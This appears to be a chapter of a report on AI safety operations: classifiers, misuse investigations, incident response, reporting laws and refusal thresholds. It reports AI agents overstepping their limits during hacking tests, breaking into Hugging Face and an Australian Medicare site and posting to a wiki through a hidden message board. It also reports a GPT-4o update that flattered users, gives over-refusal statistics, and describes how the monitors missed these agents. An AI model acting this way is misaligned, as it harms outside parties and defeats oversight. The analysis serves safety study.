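OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48 percent fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Newsroom America adds that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. This is nearly the same result, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52 percent of the flags multiplies precision by 1.9. A safety team can't work out from this ratio how many false alarms to expect, since precision could have risen from 40 percent to 77 percent or from 1 percent to 2 percent.

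Three early users reported results, but each measured something different:

| Partner | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72 percent of high-confidence flags as new abuse material | Precision at a strict threshold |
| invideo AI | One flagged case in four led to a ban | How often a flag led to enforcement |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90 percent of cases with drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall for one kind of image |

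A company may have reasons to respond to a correct flag with something other than a ban, so a ban rate of one in four does not mean that the other three flags were wrong.

OpenAI (2026) also published a model card describing how it built and tested the classifier. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first model card for any classifier of this kind. ROOST, which makes free safety software, helped launch the classifier, so it is not a neutral judge. ROOST credits OpenAI with explaining in the card why precision on a held-out test set (examples kept back from training) can be very different from precision on real traffic.

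A classifier's precision can be far lower on a live platform than on a test set simply because abuse is rarer there. Suppose a classifier recognises 90 percent of abuse images and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. On a test set with 10,000 of each, it flags 9,000 abuse images and 10 harmless ones, a precision of 99.9 percent. On a platform where one upload in 10,000 shows abuse, a million uploads contain 100 abuse images. The classifier flags 90 of them and about 1,000 harmless images, so its precision is about 8 percent. Live traffic may also contain kinds of harmless images that the test set lacked, such as medical or family holiday photographs. An organisation that adopts the classifier therefore has to measure precision on its own uploads before it decides how many reviewers to hire.

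The card's most troubling figures concern race. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the main signal flagged about 61.3 percent of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups. If the test images resemble real ones, the signal would miss abuse images of Black children about 2.5 to 4 times as often as those of children in the other groups. According to ROOST, the classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video.

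An overall recall figure would have hidden the racial gap. Rodriguez and colleagues think competing classifiers probably have similar gaps, but nobody can check because their makers publish no model cards. They praise OpenAI for disclosing the problem and say it should find the cause and show improvement. They also criticise the categories, because US racial groups do not describe how people look.

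### What Anthropic's filters cost ordinary users

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are instead meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and especially "universal" jailbreaks that work on many forbidden questions. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content that Anthropic uses to generate training examples. This list is separate from the constitution for the Claude models.

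*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version of its classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai. That is about 19 conversations, so the estimate is rough. The classifiers also added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model, which is a lot for a control that almost no honest user needs.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four designs, from older separate input and output filters to the system Anthropic built for production. The newer designs read the prompt and reply together, which helps against attackers who make each look innocent on its own. The production system is structured like DoorDash's. Its first stage is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the main model produces internally while writing its answer. The probe adds very little computation because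 the main model has already produced those numbers. Only suspicious exchanges go to the second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier.

Of the four, the production system was the most robust in attacks by human testers and the most efficient. Anthropic reported that it refused 0.05 percent of live traffic and used about a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that reads every exchange. The two refusal rates are not strictly comparable, because the first is an increase measured on a sample and the second comes from the first week of live use. Over 100 million conversations, they would mean about 380,000 and 50,000 refusals. If real attacks were as rare as in the earlier example, nearly all of those refusals would be mistakes.

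The average also doesn't show which users are refused most. If one conversation in 200 concerned biology or chemistry, and all the refusals were in those conversations, an overall refusal rate of 0.05 percent would be 10 percent among them. Fable 5's trouble with the question "What is protein?" was an error of this kind, and people who used it for other work, such as novelists or accountants, would never have noticed it.

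### What investigators see across accounts and time

Anthropic's investigators look for operations that no single exchange would reveal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those behind them included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors and state propaganda institutions.

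The Pioneer's *Anthropic foils AI misuse for cyber, bio threats* (2026) describes one of these cases, involving an espionage group linked to the Russian state. The group had built automated workflows that used AI to research domain names, register them, set up hosting and send emails. A small business might take the same steps to start a newsletter, but the group was imitating government organisations to steal passwords. It also used AI to watch for messages from computers it had broken into. Other parts of its toolkit, such as a program that steals passwords from browsers, might well have triggered an ordinary filter. The scale of the operation was visible only in the longer record, where Anthropic identified more than 20 targets, including ministries, embassies and defence companies.

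The same problem arises in the report's less technical cases. One was a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud their users. A request for help with a dating app's code looks harmless, and an investigator would probably need to see several of the apps, or how their owners treated users, to recognise the fraud. Other cases involved surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents. Software that collects social media posts has many legitimate uses, and a list of names in a different conversation may be what makes it dangerous.

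To connect accounts, investigators need something the accounts share. OpenAI suggests using usernames, email addresses and device identifiers to spot people who return after a ban. It also recently joined Lantern, a programme in which companies exchange signals about child sexual exploitation, because an offender may meet a child on one service and use another to make images.

Threat reports attract attention for their most alarming cases. *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) leads with an operation linked to Iran that used Claude to help target US naval forces. *Anthropic's Claude misuse report* (Constantin, 2026) highlights spying, weapons software and the copying of Claude's abilities, in cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. These cases are good evidence that determined groups use commercial models for serious harm, and that the models' safeguards did not stop them at the first attempt.

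The cases in Anthropic's report are poor evidence of how common the harm is. Anthropic writes that they "aren't typical misuse" and calls them the most notable and novel it has found. The report devotes about 40 pages to influence operations and 4 to scams and fraud, which probably reflects what investigators found interesting more than what most abusers do. It also leaves out every operation Anthropic failed to notice. The company published similar reports in March, August and November 2025, but they don't establish a trend, because a larger team would find more cases even if abuse stayed the same. ROOST makes the same point about child safety hotlines, whose counts reflect how much companies detect and report. A small group of companies files the overwhelming majority of reports to those hotlines.

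Only one of the cases, which concerned illicit copying, involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. This may be because the safeguards on those models are working, the groups had no access to them, the models were too new, or abusers of stronger models are harder to catch.

Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in each case and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. A group that loses access to Claude can still switch to another model.

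### The people who look at the worst material

People still have to decide whether a flagged image shows abuse or whether a threat is serious, and this work can harm them. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American content moderators over the psychological harm from their jobs. AI companies have relied on similar labour. TIME reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya, employed by the outsourcing firm Sama, to label passages describing child sexual abuse, murder and torture to train a filter. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour.

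Automation has removed some of this exposure. Once people have verified an image and added it to a hash library, software can recognise later copies without showing them to another reviewer. Rodriguez and colleagues note that classifiers also help protect investigators from the mental health risks of seeing large amounts of traumatic material and help them decide which cases to examine first.

The gain is smaller than it looks, because better filters mostly remove harmless cases from the queue. In the earlier example, reviewers who read everything the first model flagged would see 950 harmful conversations and 100,000 harmless ones. With the second model, they would see 855 harmful and 1,000 harmless. The number of harmful conversations falls by only 10%, but one reviewer could now do the work of about fifty. At five minutes a case, that reviewer would read a harmful conversation about every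 11 minutes, instead of once in nearly nine hours.

Whether this is worse depends on how the company organises the work. It could spread the cases over several people who spend the rest of the day on other work, or blur images until a reviewer needs the detail. In its guide, OpenAI advises developers to invest in training, support and a well-being programme, and to use tools that limit unnecessary exposure. Companies may not follow this advice, and outsourced staff may get less support than the company's own employees.

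Free detection tools may also bring the work to firms that have never done it. An organisation that wants OpenAI's classifier must show that it can review flagged material and report it to NCMEC. ROOST offers Coop, a free program with review queues, appeals and built-in reporting, which OpenAI's guide describes as designed with reviewers' well-being in mind. The software reduces the cost of starting, but even a ten-person company with an image editor needs someone willing to review the flagged images.

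Tired reviewers also make worse training data. DoorDash asks staff to label past cases as right or wrong before a new filter goes live, and Pereira considers about 1,000 examples a reasonable number. When the company asked for more, people stopped caring and "would just answer with anything". Those careless labels affected the scores the team used to judge whether a filter was ready.

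## Responding when something goes wrong

A flag in a review queue usually concerns one user, and a reviewer can settle it by warning the user or closing the account. An incident is a bigger failure, in which the product itself may be doing harm or the extent of the harm may still be unknown. Software companies have long handled such failures with a fixed cycle of steps, which AI companies have adapted.

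### The cycle at a shoe shop

Suppose the shoe shop with the email agent installs an update at 6 p.m. on a Friday. The update speeds up order lookups by keeping recent results in memory, but a bug sometimes gives the agent the previous customer's order. Some replies now contain a stranger's name and address.

On Saturday morning a customer writes back to ask who Mrs Okafor is. The complaint goes to the support queue, where the agent replies with an apology. To detect the fault, the shop needs a rule that sends messages like "this isn't my order" to a person, and someone on call at the weekend to read them.

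The person on call then rates the severity, using levels that the shop wrote down in advance:

| Severity | Example | Who hears about it | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Replies quote last year's returns policy | The support team, on Monday | Correct the help page |
| High | Replies contain other customers' addresses | The person on call, within 30 minutes | Stop the agent's replies |
| Critical | The agent leaks payment details, or staff cannot stop it | Everyone on call and a director, at once | Cancel the agent's login and close the database to it |

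The person on call has to rate an incident by what might be happening, because the facts aren't known yet. One wrong address could be an isolated error or the first of hundreds. If the rating is too high, the shop loses part of a Saturday but can lower the rating an hour later.

One named person takes charge of the response. That person makes the decisions, keeps a timed record and tells everyone else what is going on, while the engineers do the repair. The person in charge needs the authority to switch off the agent without first getting approval from the sales director.

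The first step is to contain the problem, before looking for its cause. At 10 a.m. the shop stops the agent's replies and holds the emails for staff. It copies the logs, since a rebuild can destroy evidence, and then rolls back the lookup software to the version from before the update.

By then the agent has sent about 600 replies. If the logs record which order each lookup returned, the shop can find the 30 bad replies and write to the customers whose addresses leaked. Without those logs, the shop has to either alarm hundreds of people or tell nobody.

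In the written review, the team asks why one person's change could reach customers on a Friday night without a test involving two customers. They don't ask whether the engineer was careless, because an engineer who expects punishment will say less next time. Someone is still responsible for finishing each repair by a set date. A month later, a different employee sends two enquiries in quick succession to the test system and checks that the bug has gone. This check is easy to skip because everyone is busy with other work by then.

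### Logs and switches

Nobody can add a log or an off switch in the middle of an incident, at least not quickly. The shop needs these beforehand:

| Log or switch | Use during an incident |
|---|---|
| A record of which model, system instructions and tools were in use at each moment | Shows what changed just before the trouble began |
| A record of every tool call and the data it returned | Shows whom the failure affected |
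| The agent's messages and written reasoning, kept for a fixed period | Helps explain why the agent acted as it did |
| A switch for the whole agent and one for each tool | Lets staff stop refunds but leave delivery questions running |
| The previous version, ready to run | Makes a rollback possible |
| An alert that reaches a person at any hour | Starts the response |

Staff also have to practise using the switches, because a rollback that nobody has tried may fail or take all day. Some releases have no switch. If a company publishes a model's weights, it can take down the download page but can't recall the copies people already have.

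### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, within days. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company linked this behaviour to mental health risks and emotional over-reliance.

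OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before launch:

| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests, which score a model on prepared questions | Generally good, including on behaviour | No launch test measured flattery |
| A/B trial, which gives a small number of users the new version | Users seemed to like it | People often like flattery |
| Expert testers, who talk to the model at length | Some said it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style | Nobody explicitly flagged flattery |

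OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time and was studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but had used them more to track progress than to stop a release.

OpenAI launched the update despite some testers' unease because the signals from users were positive, and later described this as "the wrong call". The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training signal based on such ratings. A model that had learned to please people would score well in both training and the trial.

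OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. An FMEA that took the changes one at a time could easily have missed their combined effect.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Staff changed the system instructions late that night, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the previous model on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours, to keep the service stable. Five days from launch to reversal is quick when the problem is a change in tone, but *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change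 to be subtle, so users had little reason to suspect that a new version was behind ChatGPT's enthusiasm for their plans.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user trial looks good. It began adding tests for flattery to the launch process. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try certain models early, and list known limitations when announcing updates, even small ones.

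Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, found OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin" but compared the longer one to a good review of a service outage. The longer statement explains the decision without blaming any employee, but it gives no deadlines for the repairs and names nobody responsible for them, so outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI made them. The promise to listen to uneasy testers is also hard to keep, because it matters only when the numbers are good and a launch is waiting.

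### The alert before the Hugging Face break-in

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into its systems while OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. People disagree about what the incident shows about frontier risk, but OpenAI's own account describes a slow and confused response to early warnings. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

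| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices an agent using an unauthorised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find a serious compromise of an internal service, take it offline, preserve its storage and revoke the agents' credentials |
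| July 7 | The hacking tests resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| July 19 | An OpenAI security alert starts a new investigation, and staff begin stopping the tests |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face, informs the company, and discloses its involvement the next day |

Detection worked on June 27, and the responders even found that agents were using the internal service as a message board. But they misjudged the severity, perhaps because a hacking test is supposed to produce traffic that looks like hacking, so an alert about that traffic can seem like a sign that the test is running normally.

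The response on July 5 was much stronger, but the leaders in charge of it did not know about the message board or see why the agents' communication mattered. Yet one team at the company had seen some of this activity in late May, and the June responders had identified the board. The leaders contained the technical fault they knew about and restarted the tests two days later.

OpenAI concedes the delay in both publications, writing in the blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response" and in the technical report that they "could have".

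The tests also ran without many of the safeguards that protect customers, such as system instructions, classifiers and automatic review of an agent's actions. OpenAI's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. When OpenAI later added ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software to the same kind of test, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

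OpenAI had reason to leave out some safeguards, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do and a filter that blocks hacking would spoil the measurement. That reason applies much less to monitoring, because a monitor that only reads and raises alerts need not change the result.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be generous, because during the investigation OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to make the monitor better at recognising the kinds of behaviour involved. A monitor without those improvements might have caught less, and somebody would still have had to rate the alert correctly.

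OpenAI is now writing down which behaviours require escalation, which teams must join the response, and who may pause a run, isolate a system, coordinate notifying others or approve a restart. Its monitors page staff at any hour about the most severe alerts. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it, whereas under the new rule staff would be expected to pause it unless they could show that the alarm was false.

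How well this works depends on the monitor's precision. If nine out of ten severe alerts are false, responders will tire of them just as users tire of permission requests, and researchers will resent every pause. The rule also requires a working mechanism for stopping tests. In August, OpenAI was still developing tools to halt every test of a given type across the company and to end a test automatically when nobody responds to the alert.

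### Telling Australia

An agent OpenAI was using internally breached an Australian government website on June 19, 2026. The site publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Somebody had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it retrieved public and non-public data. The government says the agent accessed no personal information.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament:

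| Delay | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by August 12 | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email on September 10 | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days |

Slow detection explains most of the first delay. OpenAI found the breach during a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. The second delay is harder to excuse, because by then the security team had documented the breach and knew which government it concerned. A company may reasonably spend a few days checking the facts, but it can send a short warning first and the details later.

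OpenAI then emailed the wrong address, one that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 a.m., and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. It described a "security vulnerability" that an OpenAI model had identified and explained what the model had done with it. Because it read like a polite report from an outside researcher, the agency handled it that way and first checked whether the weakness was real. The agency did not confirm that until September 15.

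Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it gave notice unacceptable. OpenAI replied that it had notified the organisations and was giving them technical information. *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on September 22, twelve days after the email in which it had offered one. The government has since closed the portal, moved the data to more secure systems and set up a taskforce, which will also consider whether anyone committed a crime.

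Services Australia has been slow to report its own data breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* cites an audit of 165 breaches that the agency reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. In 117 of them, the agency had known about the breach for at least 50 days before reporting it. OpenAI's 29 days is short by comparison, but the comparison is imperfect because the agency was reporting its own breaches to a regulator, while OpenAI's model was the intruder and the victim didn't know.

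### What companies must report

No general law in the United States requires a company to report every harmful failure of an AI product. California and New York have passed narrower laws on frontier models, which they define as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California's law is already in force, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, summarises the New York law as amended in March 2026.

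| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after the developer discovers the incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who gets the usual report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
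| Anonymised public summaries | Yearly from January 2027 | From January 2028 |

New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to report an incident, and up to $3 million for later ones. Because of the law's wording on reasonable belief, a company can't postpone the reporting deadline simply by delaying the meeting at which it would declare an incident.

Both laws apply only to a "critical safety incident", which they define almost identically to cover three kinds of event. The first is death or bodily injury caused by stolen or altered model weights, or by loss of control of a model. The second is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, through specified means such as weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or a model that evades control.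 The third is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California's law excludes such deception when it happens during a test designed to provoke it.

Most of the failures described so far fall outside these definitions. A flattering update, a chatbot that flirts with children, a deleted customer database and a leak of job applicants' records need not cause bodily injury or a billion dollars of damage. A loan app that wrongly refuses consultants for years does not qualify either, because the laws count only harm from a single incident. The definitions also usually exclude scams and harassment that people carry out with a chatbot. Despite its size, the theft from Binance would probably not qualify, because people directed it. A bank or shoe shop that uses another company's model is not a frontier developer, so it has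 no duty to report under either law.

Other laws cover some of these harms. Child sexual abuse material must be reported, and privacy laws often require notice when personal data leaks. But nobody has to notify a regulator just because a chatbot encouraged people's harmful ideas over a weekend.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the Hugging Face break-in either, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls this a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself asked the state in August 2026 to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards".

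The Medicare breach caused no injury and no damage on that scale, so it too seems to fall outside the reporting requirements. If it had counted, and OpenAI discovered it on August 12, the deadline would have been August 15 in New York and August 27 in California. OpenAI emailed Australia on September 10. A report to either state might still not have reached Australia, because these provisions require notice to state offices, or to a suitable authority in an emergency, but not to the victim. California also exempts the reports from public records requests. Its officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law does not list foreign governments.

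Neither law requires reports of near misses, which are failures that happened to do no harm. The June 27 alert might have been one if OpenAI had stopped the test. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and discusses how compulsory reports above a threshold can work alongside voluntary channels and reports of near misses. A voluntary channel would suit the smaller failures of AI products, because companies could share what they learned without treating every bad reply as a legal matter. However, companies could also choose not to report failures that embarrass them.

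OpenAI had done so before it wrote to Australia. Its agents had written to outside websites, including a dormant German wiki for software developers, where researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts. The researchers published their findings on September 4, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. OpenAI promised rules for reporting such behaviour and announced a framework later that month.

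## Choosing between safety, usefulness, privacy and freedom

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI decided that when a severe alert occurs, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company will interrupt some harmless tests so that it misses fewer dangerous ones. Every filter, age check and reporting policy involves a similar choice between acting on harmless cases and missing harmful ones, and no setting is neutral. A firm makes this choice even if it never discusses its threshold or has no filter at all, in which case it accepts every harm that a filter would have caught.

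### When to act on a suspicion

Suppose a reviewer estimates that a flagged user will harm someone with probability p. If the company acts and the user is harmless, somebody bears a cost, C1. If the company does nothing and the user is dangerous, the cost is C2. Over many such cases, acting costs (1 − p) × C1 on average, and doing nothing costs p × C2. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

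which rearranges to

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If a missed harm counts 99 times as much as a wrongful action, the company should act when the probability that a user is dangerous is above 1 percent. If the two count equally, it should act above 50 percent. A company that acts on cases at exactly 1 percent accepts 99 wrongful actions for every dangerous user it acts against.

The table applies the rule to a user whose messages suggest stalking. The harm values are invented, and the unit is the harm of one unnecessary warning. C2 includes only the harm the action would have prevented, so it varies by row.

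| Action | What happens if the user is harmless | C1 | C2 | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The user is annoyed | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Refusal | A novelist or a frightened victim goes without help | 10 | 190 | 5% |
| Ban | The user loses saved work and perhaps a tool needed for a job | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Police report | Officers question or detain an innocent person | 3,000 | 7,000 | 30% |

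If the reviewer puts the probability at 10 percent, the company warns the user and refuses the request, but doesn't close the account or call the police. Someone who thinks a mistaken police visit is only a tenth as bad would set C1 at 300, which lowers the threshold for calling the police to about 4 percent, and so would call them. This person disagrees with the company about how bad the mistake is, not about the evidence. An engineer who picks a threshold because it "gives good results" has also judged how bad each mistake would be, perhaps without noticing.

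C2 also depends on how well the action works. A ban does little against someone who simply opens a second account. If bans prevented only a tenth of the harm assumed in the table, C2 would fall from 800 to 80 and the threshold would rise to 71 percent.

The rule needs a real probability, and a classifier's score usually isn't one. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 30 of every 100 cases scored at 30 percent turn out to be harmful. A company can check calibration for spam, because it soon learns which messages were spam, but it can hardly do so for violence, which is rare and usually happens out of its sight. A successful intervention also removes the evidence, because if the police visit a man and nothing happens, nobody knows whether he would have acted without the visit.

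Rights do not fit the formula well either. Most people would object to punishing 99 innocent users to stop one guilty one, even if the formula favoured it. A defender of the rule can reply that C1 was too low, but a higher C1 still doesn't give users a chance to hear the accusation and answer it. Their right to that hearing limits what the company may do to them.

The formula also adds up the harm to everyone, so a thousand mistaken refusals count the same whether they are spread over all users or fall on a few hundred nurses. And a company may count only the harm to itself. A missed attack brings lawsuits and headlines, while a nurse who gets no answer closes the window. Such a company will probably be too cautious after a scandal and not cautious enough when it is losing customers to a less restrictive rival.

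### Refusing people who had good reasons to ask

A parent whose toddler has swallowed some tablets and a person thinking about an overdose may both ask how much of a medicine is dangerous. A security engineer and an attacker may both ask whether a piece of code has a vulnerability. Refusing to answer fails the parent and the engineer, but it may protect the person considering an overdose and the attacker's potential victims. Refusal protects less when the answer is printed on the medicine's packaging.

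Researchers measure over-refusal mainly with harmless questions that look dangerous. XSTest, a 2023 set of 250 such questions, includes one about how to "kill" a computer process. One version of Meta's Llama 2 flatly refused 38 percent of them. In 2024, Meta's CyberSecEval 2 tested models with legitimate security requests that sounded like attacks. One model refused about 70 percent, while most of the others refused fewer than 15 percent. Companies have long since replaced these models, so the figures are better evidence of how widely models can differ than of how often a current one refuses.

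The 0.05 percent refusal rate of Anthropic's newer classifiers is much lower, but it is an average over all live traffic, while these tests consist of trick questions. Neither result shows how often nurses or penetration testers are refused. To find out, a company would have to sample conversations by subject and have doctors or security engineers judge the refusals.

A company can also make caution less of a burden on honest users. With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI began training models to focus on whether their answer would be safe, rather than only on whether to refuse the request. It calls this approach safe completions. The security engineer might get an explanation of the type of flaw and how to fix it, without a working attack. Because the honest user gets most of what they wanted, this lowers C1 in the threshold rule, so the model can be careful at lower probabilities. The approach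 helps less when the honest user needs exactly the dangerous detail, and vetted access programmes exist for those users.

OpenAI chose a blunter control on October 30, 2026. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, even when that detail is available on other websites. ChatGPT will refuse to reconstruct how an attack unfolded or how the attacker was armed, and it will not compare attacks in detail by the harm they did. OpenAI wrote that the limits apply "regardless of a user’s age or reason for asking." Users can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to spot warning signs.

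The argument for these limits is that some attackers study earlier ones, and a chatbot cannot verify that someone who claims to be a historian is one. The argument against them is that historians, reporters and people who plan school security lose a research tool, while a determined attacker can find the same facts elsewhere. Honest users can also find them elsewhere with some extra work, so the loss to most of them is modest. A low threshold seems defensible here even if the limits prevent little harm, though OpenAI has given no estimate of how much harm they prevent or how much they hinder honest users.

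For other information that someone could misuse, OpenAI follows the threshold rule more closely. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will answer the same question more conservatively when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence. Those signs raise the estimated probability of harm. OpenAI has not defined them, and says it is still working on how to recognise them reliably.

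### Reading private conversations

A model can adjust to a user's recent chats only if the company keeps them. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would keep consumer conversations for up to five years if the user allowed training on them, and for 30 days after deletion otherwise. It could keep conversations for up to two years if they broke its rules. Short retention protects people who confide in a chatbot about an illness or a marriage, but keeping conversations longer helps investigators find harmful plans that develop slowly.

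Companies don't fully control who reads a log once it exists. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. The users had no part in the dispute. The obligation to keep new conversations ended that September.

The hardest privacy decision is whether to report a user to the police. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a person in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Reviewers examined the account, and OpenAI banned it for breaking the usage policy. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen staff debated what to do. Some read the messages as a sign of real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but they decided not to. On February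 10, 2026, the account's owner, then 18, killed two family members at home and six people at a school before dying by suicide.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had found no "credible and imminent planning" in what it could see in June 2025, so nothing met its threshold for a referral (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI has also argued that making too many reports would cause harm, because an unexpected police visit can be distressing.

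Knowing how this case ended makes the decision look easier than it was. To judge it fairly, we would need to know how many other accounts looked equally alarming that summer and came to nothing. If there were a thousand, reporting every such account would have meant a thousand mistaken police visits, but if there were ten, the decision not to report this one is very hard to defend. OpenAI has not published the number, but a company is unlikely to have a dozen people debate a routine flag, so the account was probably one of a fairly small group.

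The requirement that a threat be imminent also worked badly with the ban. Waiting for clearer evidence makes sense if the company will see that evidence when it comes. By closing the account, OpenAI lost sight of what the user was doing, or thought it had. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public, although it has a system for recognising people it has banned. For eight months, nobody at OpenAI was watching a person whom some of its staff considered dangerous.

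OpenAI had already begun to loosen its criteria before the attack. O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to report it. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April 2026 for not reporting the account, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

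British Columbia sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September. The province alleges that the review team recommended a referral and that management rejected the advice (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). It argues that one phone call could have prevented the attack. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI has asked a U.S. court to dismiss dozens of similar suits by victims and families, arguing that Canadian courts should hear them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In its motions, it points out that the case involves local policing, mental health treatment and firearms regulation. OpenAI has also refused to give the province the conversations, so the public can't judge how clear the warning was.

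### What happened after OpenAI began reporting more

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and says they are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges.

Governments can obtain user data from OpenAI through valid legal process, or in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury.

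| Requests from governments to OpenAI | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| For data other than the content of conversations | 224 | 620 |
| For the content of conversations | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency requests | 10 | 28 |

The later figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page and the earlier ones from its report on that half-year, when it disclosed data for 62 of the 75 content requests and one of the 10 emergency requests. If these rates have not changed much, OpenAI now contacts the police on its own initiative more often than the authorities ask it for conversations. The comparison is rough, since one request can cover several accounts. But officials generally have to meet a legal standard before they can get a user's messages, while a company starts from its own criteria when it makes a referral.

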